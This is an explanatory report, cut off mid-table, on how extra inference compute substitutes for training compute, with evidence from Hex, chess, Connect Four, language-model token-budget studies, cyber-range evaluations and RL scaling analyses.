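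The later AlphaStar played under the tighter limit, with a camera that showed only part of the map, and still reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. Depending on the race, it averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, compared with 234 to 317 for people. TLO, by then a member of the project and a co-author, said playing against it felt very fair. The program would still have an advantage at equal action rates, because people waste more of their actions on repeated commands, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* points out. AlphaStar's rating shows that a network can reach the top league within these limits. But because this version had also gone through new training, we can't tell from its rating whether the December 2018 network would have beaten MaNa under them.

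## How much training can extra thinking time replace?

In the board game Hex, a program with a tenth of the training compute can play equally well if it uses about fifteen times as much computation per move, according to an experiment in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). This is an *exchange rate*, the factor of extra operational compute that gives the same gain as a stated factor of extra training compute. The rate holds only over a limited range, and it varies with the task and the network.

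### The Hex experiment

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. There are no draws. On small boards a program can learn to play perfectly, so Jones set perfect play at 0 on the Elo scale.

Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 programs on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron (a unit that computes one sum), and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved copies of the programs as they trained, which gave about 2,800 snapshots to compare. Every search during training examined 64 positions, or nodes.

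Jones first tested the programs with the same 64-node search used in training. Above a minimum amount of training, the best programs gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's training compute therefore won about 70% of their games. Each step up in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold.

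Then Jones varied the search in testing from 1 node to 512, without changing the weights, and worked out the least compute of each kind that reached a given rating on the 9 by 9 board. The results fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀(operational compute) = 29 − 1.2 × log₁₀(training compute) + 0.004 × Elo

A program trained with 10^14 FLOP needs about 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP per move to reach a rating of −1,000, which is 1,000 points below perfect play. With 10^15 FLOP of training, it needs only 10^7 FLOP per move. This is a reduction by a factor of 16, which Jones gives as about 15.

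Under the same formula, ten times the operational compute alone adds about 250 points, and ten times the training compute alone adds about 300. The gain from training was much larger in the first test, at 500 points, probably because the better-trained programs there also tended to have larger networks, so their 64-node searches used more computation per move.

More training can no longer replace search once the search has shrunk to a single node. After that, only a smaller network could reduce the compute used per move.

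### One position or all of them

Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less operational compute than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. In absolute amounts, it does take far less. In the example above, 9 × 10^14 FLOP of extra training saves 1.5 × 10^8 FLOP on each move, so the extra training reduces total compute only after six million moves.

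Jones's explanation is that a search at run time has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Training doesn't improve a network's judgment of all positions equally. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) examined networks that had learned Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The networks' errors grew as positions became rarer. Yet a conventional solving program needed far less time for the rare positions, which mostly come late in the game, when few continuations remain.

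So in Connect Four, search takes the least compute in the positions where training has helped least. This isn't necessarily true of other games, as KataGo's trouble with the ring of stones shows.

### Other games, other rates

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured how much training improves play in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board each turn. In both games, ten times the training compute added about 220 Elo points, less than half as much as in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why. The reason may be differences between the games, or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

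These figures cover only training, but how much search it takes to replace training depends on what each contributes. If extra training adds fewer points in one game than in another, and extra search adds the same in both, it takes less search to make up for missing training in the first game.

In a separate test, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four networks the same operational compute per move, so the smallest could search up to a hundred times as many steps as the largest. That advantage didn't make up for a much weaker network. Larger networks played better, up to the size at which the compute limit allowed too little search.

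Extra search can also lose value as it accumulates. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess network for two and a half days on eight GPUs, then tested the same weights with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
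| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

By Jones's formula, every tenfold increase in search would add the same number of points. For this chess network, the last tenfold increase added less than a third as much as the step from 100 to 1,000. Draws and the parallel simulations in the two largest searches may account for some of the decline, and the ratings are uncertain by about 50 points either way, but these errors are too small to explain the whole drop. Someone who measured the exchange rate at 100 searches would badly overestimate how much training search could replace at 100,000.

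### Five techniques compared

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson collected the evidence on five ways of trading between training compute and operational compute. For each, they estimated the span, the range over which the trade stays reasonably efficient, which they defined as a marginal rate better than 6 to 1. The table converts their estimates from orders of magnitude into factors and splits repeated sampling into two cases.

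| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in operational compute | Span as systems grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 | 5 | No change |
| Tree search | 40 | 40 | Shrinks to nothing near perfect play |
| Pruning | about 10 | about 10 | Grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Grows |
| Repeated sampling, costly to check | 10 | 28 | No change |
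| Chain of thought | not measured | not measured | Unknown |

Pruning removes a model's least important weights and retrains the rest. Like training a smaller model on more data, it uses more training compute to reduce operational compute. Tree search and repeated sampling usually use more operational compute instead, which reduces the training compute needed.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment on tree search. Among weak programs, about 40 times the operational compute replaced ten times the training, a worse rate than Jones's average. Among strong programs, the rate was almost the reverse, with 40 times the training replacing only about 13 times the operational compute. To get much past −500 Elo, a program needed more search as well as a larger network.

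The trade-off disappeared at perfect play. One combination of training and operational compute used the least of both, and a program with less of either could not reach perfect play by using more of the other.

The thousandfold saving from repeated sampling is the least certain entry. It applies to problems such as programming exercises, where a computer can test every attempt with little compute. Villalobos and Atkinson got this figure by extending their fitted curve over twice the range of their data, and they had low confidence in the result. In similar data on mathematics problems, the gains levelled off.

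Developers can combine techniques. In Hex, using tree search while also changing the balance of network size and data gave a span close to the sum of the two separate spans, in orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that spans would usually add up this way, since many techniques work in similar ways. They expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, except where answers are easy to check.

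This comparison predates reasoning models. In 2023, researchers could choose whether to ask a model to write out its steps, but they had little data on what happened as the steps grew longer, so the last row is empty.

### Newer evidence from language models

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a useful rule of thumb that increasing operational compute tenfold is worth roughly a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, or 0.7 of an order of magnitude. (Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.) Ord took the underlying range, 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude, from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, so the rule is more a summary of earlier results than a new measurement.

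Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times as much compute per task. In the 2023 comparison, only repeated sampling with checks that take little compute covered a range that wide. Ord also warns that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which no amount of operational compute improves performance.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) measures the trade-off more directly by comparing copies of OLMo-2-32B, an open 32-billion-weight model, saved at different points in its pre-training. The researchers gave each copy school mathematics problems along with faulty reasoning, then added the word "Wait" up to twice to prompt it to continue and perhaps notice the error. Copies with more pre-training needed less operational compute to solve the same number of problems. The trade-off therefore exists in language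 models too, at least on this task, though the study plots it without giving a single exchange rate.

Villalobos and Atkinson had expected extra thinking time to be a poor substitute for training on factual knowledge, since a model can't deduce a fact it never learned. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models look up passages from their own pre-training data while answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, this helped as much as about five times the pre-training compute. But the gain came largely from access to the text, so it is not purely an exchange of operational compute for training compute.

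Theory suggests that extra thinking time doesn't replace training at a single fixed rate. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified system whose developer can either add training examples or generate more candidate answers and let a scoring model choose among them. Generating more candidates helps more when the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

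The rate also depends on how developers trained the model. Roberts and colleagues compared small language models with equal training compute and equal operational compute. A model with 37 million weights could make 27 attempts at each question with the compute that a model with 901 million weights used for about one. On a set of simple reasoning questions, the small model, which had trained on much more data, found a correct answer 57.9% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the large one.

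Small models trained for longer did best on all eight tasks. However, a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct, which assumes someone can recognise the right answer. All the models also had fewer than a billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

### The cheapest mix

An exchange rate tells developers how many times more operational compute they need to offset a given proportional cut in training compute, but their costs depend on the absolute amounts of each. To find the cheapest combination, suppose performance depends only on T × I^a, where T is the training compute, I is the operational compute per use, and a is the weight of operational compute relative to training. In Hex, a = 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

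A developer trains the model once and runs it n times, for a total of T + nI. If the required performance is a fixed number K, then:

1. Training compute must be T = K × I^(−a).
2. The total is K × I^(−a) + nI.
3. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to I is zero: −aK × I^(−a−1) + n = 0.
4. Multiplying by I and rearranging gives nI = aK × I^(−a), which is aT.

So the total operational compute, *nI*, should be *a* times the training compute. Epoch AI derives the same result in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, and concludes that developers should allocate similar amounts of compute to both, since the evidence suggests that *a* is fairly close to 1.

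For example, let a = 1 and suppose a task requires T × I = 10^40. The cheapest designs for one use and for a million uses are:

| Uses | Training compute | Operational compute per use | Total operational compute | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^23 | 10^17 | 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |

Both designs perform equally well, but the million-use design gets a thousand times more training and a thousand times less thinking time on each use. Running the one-use design a million times would take about 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the minimum for that many uses. Training the million-use design for a single use would also take 500 times the minimum for one use.

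With the value of a for Hex, going from one use to a million uses would raise training compute about 530-fold and cut operational compute per use about 1,900-fold.

Long thinking suits a single showcase match because the developer pays for the extra computation only once, while extra training would improve play in many positions that never arise. For a mass product, more training makes more sense because every user benefits from it and any saving on each answer is repeated millions of times.

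AlphaGo's five formal games against Fan Hui used at most about 8% as many GPU-hours as its three main training stages, still well below the theoretical balance. But the games' time limits restricted how long it could think, and its shrinking gains from extra hardware suggest that *a* was not constant, although the formula assumes it is.

The thousandfold shifts in the example are also far larger than the 40-fold range measured for tree search. A developer preparing for a million uses might remove all the search and still use more compute for operation than for training. Epoch AI thinks its conclusion is most likely to fail because developers may run out of known ways to save operational compute while demand keeps growing. Developers also have to choose T before they know n.

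A larger network uses more computation for every token, so the same I, measured in FLOP, produces a shorter answer. By the square-root rule of thumb, a network trained with ten times the compute needs about three times as much compute to generate each token. Ord estimates that this roughly triples total compute for a service that already uses most of its compute for operation. Making every answer ten times longer would raise the total nearly tenfold.

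### Exchangeable is not equivalent

Extra thinking time may not make up for very little training. Taken literally, Jones's formula implies that a 9 by 9 Hex program trained with only 10^11 FLOP could come within 250 points of perfect play by using about 6 × 10^14 FLOP per move. But Jones's other results indicate that a program with that little training plays no better than random on that board with a 64-node search.

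The experiment doesn't support extending the formula that far. The largest search had 512 nodes, and any one snapshot's rating levelled off as its search grew. The straight line in the formula comes from combining many snapshots, each useful over its own range. To keep moving along that line, a developer has to keep switching to networks with more or different training.

Extra operational compute can't replace the training that makes it useful. The network determines how much each extra step of search helps, as it did for AlphaGo. Similarly, the OLMo-2 copies with more pre-training pointed out errors in the reasoning more often when prompted to continue.

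Two programs with equal ratings can play differently. KataGo's losses to a weak attacker showed that a highly rated program can still have a particular weakness. A better-trained program that searches less could have the same rating but lose to different opponents.

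## How does extra operational compute help a language model, and where do the gains stop?

Extra operational compute lets a language model reason for longer, make several attempts at a task and choose among them, or take more steps with tools such as a program that runs code. The gains are largest when the model, its software or its user can check the result. They usually stop when the model lacks information it needs or keeps returning to the same wrong answer. On some simple questions, longer reasoning makes a model less accurate.

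OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1 showed the score on one mathematics test rising with the computation spent on each question. Researchers have since tested many other tasks, and the results vary much more.

### Longer reasoning

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so a model can do only so many calculations in sequence before it has to produce a token. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. To multiply 47 by 86, a model might:

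1. write that 47 × 80 = 3,760
2. write that 47 × 6 = 282
3. read both results back as part of its input, and add them to get 4,042.

Every later forward pass can use the results a model has already written, so the model can work through a calculation that is too long for one pass. The model can also check a step, find a mistake and try another method. Reasoning models learn these habits in training, and a user can then let them think for longer without changing the weights.

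Longer chains also create more chances for error. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time and one uncorrected mistake makes the answer wrong. Without corrections, a 100-step chain succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The gain from a longer chain therefore depends on how often the model corrects its own mistakes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) cites research in which accuracy rose and then fell as chains grew longer, partly because errors accumulated.

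### Many attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and k the number of attempts.

1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
2. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k.
3. At least one therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

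For a hard question with p = 1%:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the first few attempts each add almost one percentage point to the chance that at least one succeeds. Later attempts add less, because an earlier one is more likely to have already succeeded. If the chance per attempt is only 0.01%, it takes about 10,000 attempts to reach a 63% chance of at least one success, and if it is zero, no number of attempts will help.

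The formula applies to one question at a time, so a model's average score on a test isn't enough to predict how much repeated attempts will help. A model that averages 1% might have a 1% chance on every question, or it might always solve one question in a hundred and never solve the rest. With 100 attempts per question, the first model would find a right answer to about 63% of the questions, while the second would still be at 1%.

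Even if one of the attempts is right, someone still has to identify it. Picking one of the 100 attempts at random gives a right answer 1% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

### Votes and checkers

If nobody can check the answers, the software can run the model several times and return the most common answer. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority of 11 attempts is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%.

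Voting selects the model's most common answer, so it reduces accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. In the example with p = 1%, suppose the model gives one wrong answer in 30% of its attempts. After 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is right, but the vote will almost certainly select that wrong answer.

A checker can pick out a rare right answer. For a programming task, it might be a set of tests, and for other tasks, a second model that scores each answer. A perfect checker would turn the whole 63% into correct final answers.

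A checker that makes mistakes can erase much of this gain. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts with p = 1%, it would accept about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is therefore right only about half the time, however many attempts the model makes. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the first accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time.

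### More turns with tools

An agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes. The software adds each command's output to the text, and the model reads it before choosing the next command. Extra turns can therefore give the model new information, while a longer chain of reasoning can draw only on the question and the model's weights. For example, if a program crashes, the error message may show which line to fix.

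Long runs take a lot of tokens. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model receives the full history every time, it will have read about 5 million tokens after 100 turns. (The software can store the calculations for earlier text, so the compute usually grows more slowly than the token count.)

For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, AISI compared how long each one takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the human time, and hour-long tasks took millions. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking exercises only when they could use at least 10 million tokens.

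### Changing only the token budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave each model much larger token budgets than usual and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, so a single long run also shows whether a smaller budget would have been enough.

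Each model made ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five of the runs the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer was saved. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaced the earlier turns. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the top of its usual range.

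| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Increase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks using typed commands | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
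| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small because the usual budgets for these tests were already large, so the models had made most of their gains before the comparison began. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two tests by about 25%, so the small gains don't mean that software tasks need little computation.

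The HealthBench result is much stronger evidence of a limit, since using over 600 times as many tokens barely improved performance. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge to improve, but McFadyen and colleagues can't rule out that their grading or software hid some gains. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

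Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three tests, the effect of feedback was not statistically significant.

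Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall, because models that found a working solution kept it.

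Most runs without feedback ended before the tokens ran out. The software stopped a run when the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row, and this rule ended 92% to 100% of those runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. A larger token budget alone would probably have changed little on these three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up all their tokens, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget.

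The same total budget can also go to one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded.

| Test | Solved by one long run | Solved by at least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
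| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |

(For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, "solved" here means scoring above the median.)

Splitting the budget raises k in the formula for repeated attempts, but it can lower p because each attempt gets fewer tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better than one long run once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, ten runs needed more than 9 million tokens to do better, and three of the newer models still did worse with ten runs than with one. The large gain on HealthBench suggests that a fresh start can help where more work on the same attempt doesn't, but only if someone can recognise the best answer.

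### When longer reasoning doesn't help

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. One task was to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probability added to the question. The answer is always two. The test had 2,500 such questions, each with one to five distracting statements.

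Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly when it did little or no reasoning. Its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it was prompted to reason more, and to about 80% when the distracting details were code snippets. In its written reasoning, the model kept returning to the irrelevant details and tried to use everything in the question.

The effect depended on the model. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the version with probability statements, and more reasoning improved its answers on the version with code. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not hurt performance.

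Gema and colleagues also tested the models without telling them how long to reason, then compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. When questions included five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This is weaker evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 did better when prompted to reason for longer, but without such prompts its longer answers were worse than its shorter ones.

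More reasoning also does little when the deciding evidence isn't available yet. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 decisions from records of AI agents doing software engineering and machine-learning research. Each was a choice between two directions, and later work showed which was better. They gave other models the record up to each decision and asked them to choose. To get a decision right, a model had to pick the better direction with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

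GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol were each tested at three levels of reasoning effort. Luna scored 2.2 points better at the highest level than at the lowest, while Sol scored 0.2 points worse. Both models reasoned longest about decisions that only substantial further work could settle. These were also the hardest decisions, on which 14 models averaged 21%. An agent facing such a decision might do better to use its extra compute to try both directions.

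Missing knowledge also limits the gains from extra operational compute. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that longer reasoning did not reliably improve answers to questions that depend on facts. Villalobos and Atkinson had expected this result.

In some experiments, the amount of reasoning changes much less than the requested budget. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which prompts asked Qwen3-8B to use a certain number of tokens on school mathematics problems. The model used 433 tokens on average when the prompt requested 256, and 735 when it requested 1,024. Accuracy stayed flat, but the amount of reasoning had increased only 1.7 times, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of four times as much reasoning.

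### Questions about images

Extra reasoning also helps less when a model has misread a picture. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that are easy for people. (It is unrelated to Humanity's Last Exam.) They found that extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text questions.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* includes a question that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. If a model misreads a colour, its answer can be wrong even if the rest of its reasoning is flawless. A tool that enlarges part of the picture might help more than a longer chain of reasoning.

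*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) supports this explanation with a different set of visual questions. It attributes 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts to misperceiving something visible in the image, 41% to missing something hidden or implied, such as an earlier event, and only 5% to faulty logic. Longer reasoning might still help with some of the hidden or implied details, since they have to be inferred.

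Humanity's First Exam also tests reliability. Google designed it to measure whether a model can answer a question, and slightly altered versions of it, correctly every time instead of just once. Although repeated attempts make at least one success more likely, they reduce the chance that every attempt succeeds. For example, a model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent attempts would get all five right 86% of the time.

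### The Zero Energy test

The largest budgets go to agents on long tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models' safeguards against hacking were switched off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* says that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded.

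Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model will always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The network also had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to reach the same result.

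The reason GPT-5.6 Sol failed is less clear, because Mathur gives median costs for both Astra models but no budget for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all three models could use the same number of tokens, the difference came from the models themselves, including how well they used those tokens. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller budget, it may have stopped too early on some runs. Either way, the three models have different weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of operational compute.

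The successful runs suggest that a large budget was necessary. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At the median run's price per token, $50 buys about 22 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million tokens, even GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed every time.

AISI's earlier and easier network, The Last Ones, gives better evidence about token budgets because AISI tracked how many of the attack's 32 steps each model had completed as it used more tokens. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32. No model completed them all with fewer than 30 million tokens.

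McFadyen and colleagues examined five models' progress on this network up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond its abilities. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, but only after completing most of the attack.

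## How much recent progress comes from running models for longer?

Longer runs probably produced most of the gains when companies introduced reasoning models in 2024 and early 2025. They explain less of the progress since then, because newer models also predict text better and match old scores at a tiny fraction of the old cost. The contributions of longer runs and training can't be separated exactly, because training makes long runs useful.

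### Two changes in one release

Developers make a reasoning model by putting a pre-trained model through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems with answers that software can check, and training adjusts the weights to make successful chains of steps more likely. This improves the model's answers at any given length and makes longer answers worth the extra compute. Answers often get longer during training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went through RL directly after pre-training, went from answers of about 500 tokens to about 9,000.

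Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models. But a reasoning model differs from its predecessor both in its weights and in how long it runs, so this finding doesn't show whether training compute or operational compute was responsible.

Suppose a company tests an old model and its successor at two answer lengths. The scores are invented:

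| | 1,000 tokens per answer | 30,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
| New model, after RL | 30% | 80% |

The company used to run the old model at 1,000 tokens and now runs the new one at 30,000, and its score has risen by 60 points. If we change the model first and then the length, we attribute 10 points to training and 50 to longer answers. If we change the length first, we attribute 5 points to longer answers and 55 to training. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because 45 of the points appear only when both things change. Much of the disagreement about reasoning models is over how to attribute those points.

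### Ord's estimate

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) examines what happened when companies used RL to turn ordinary models into reasoning models. RL raised scores somewhat at the same answer length. It also let the models make good use of answers about 30 times longer, and the extra length raised scores much more. The RL added only about 1% to the cost of training, while answers 30 times longer cost about 30 times as much every time someone uses the model.

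To see whether more RL would change this picture, Ord went back to OpenAI's two charts for o1, which show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that each axis covered a factor of about 100.

1. A hundredfold increase in operational compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
2. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.
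3. RL therefore added about half as many points per order of magnitude. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL.

Comparing odds instead of percentages accounts for scores near 0% or 100% being harder to move. Operational compute raised the odds of a right answer from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. RL raised them from about 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4. RL was again half as effective on a logarithmic scale, since 4 is the square root of 16.

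OpenAI's chart for o3, which uses another version of AIME, fits this estimate. Across o1 and o3, 10,000 times as much RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then compared the models at several answer lengths. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, so he estimated that o1 would need about three times as many tokens to match o3, and it did. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a software engineering test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but Ord assumed that increase, so the GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence.

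Under the resulting rule, ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as three times the operational compute, and 10,000 times the RL compute gives the same gain as 100 times the operational compute. Ord extends the rule to pre-training using earlier estimates from Jones and Epoch AI that 100 times the training compute gives about the same gain as 1,000 times the operational compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute, so a similar gain from RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. The millionfold figure is very uncertain because it combines a rate measured largely on board games with one read off a few charts, and extends both well past their data.

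### Why RL was cheap at first

RL began as such a small part of training compute that developers could increase it many times over without raising the total much. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute affects the total, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8× |
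| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2× |

By Ord's rule, every row gives the same improvement as tripling the length of answers. The first row is good value for a company with many users, because the company pays for training only once. The third row is far more expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that row's starting point in July 2025.

Ord expected that the other leading companies could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase. After that, he thought, the only way to improve models with more compute would be to run them for longer, which gives them more time to solve a problem but doesn't make them more intelligent.

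### Objections

More training can raise the level at which longer runs stop helping. If an old model levels off at 40%, no number of extra tokens will bring it to a new model's 80%, and we can't estimate the difference from an exchange rate measured below 40%. Taken literally, Ord's rule implies that a model from before a 10,000-fold increase in RL could match its successor by using 100 times as much operational compute, which is hard to believe if the older model never learned to use a long answer.

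Ord accepts that RL makes longer answers useful and thinks this may be its most important legacy for language models. But he argues that users still have to pay for the longer answers to benefit. Replying to critics, he estimated that RL's improvements at a fixed answer length would make up only about 20% of future gains. He assumed that developers would increase operational compute by twice as many orders of magnitude as RL compute, and that each order of magnitude would yield twice the gain, so operational compute would contribute four times as much as RL.

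RL's poor return might also improve. Ord connects it to how little a model learns from each attempt, which gives it less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training does. But inefficiency by a constant factor only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis, without making it flatter.

If answers get longer during training, the curve of performance against RL compute could become flatter. When answer length grows in proportion to the number of training rounds, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the rounds. This alone could halve the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Developers could avoid some of that loss by controlling answer length. They could also add more and better practice problems, which they had less reason to do while extra RL compute cost so little.

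Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of long runs, as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network on the moves its search had chosen. A language model could similarly learn to immediately answer a question that its predecessor needed 30,000 tokens to answer. Longer runs would have produced the gain, but it would now be in the model's weights, and users would no longer have to pay for those runs.

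Finally, companies change more than RL between releases. A newer model may have a better pre-trained base or better training methods, and Ord's comparisons include those improvements in the gains from RL. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make it possible to check the first of these.

### Progress before any reasoning

*Pre-training loss* measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers can measure it before RL begins. Longer answers don't affect it, because the model only predicts existing text during the test.

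In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The table uses numbers from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The capability index is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

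| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
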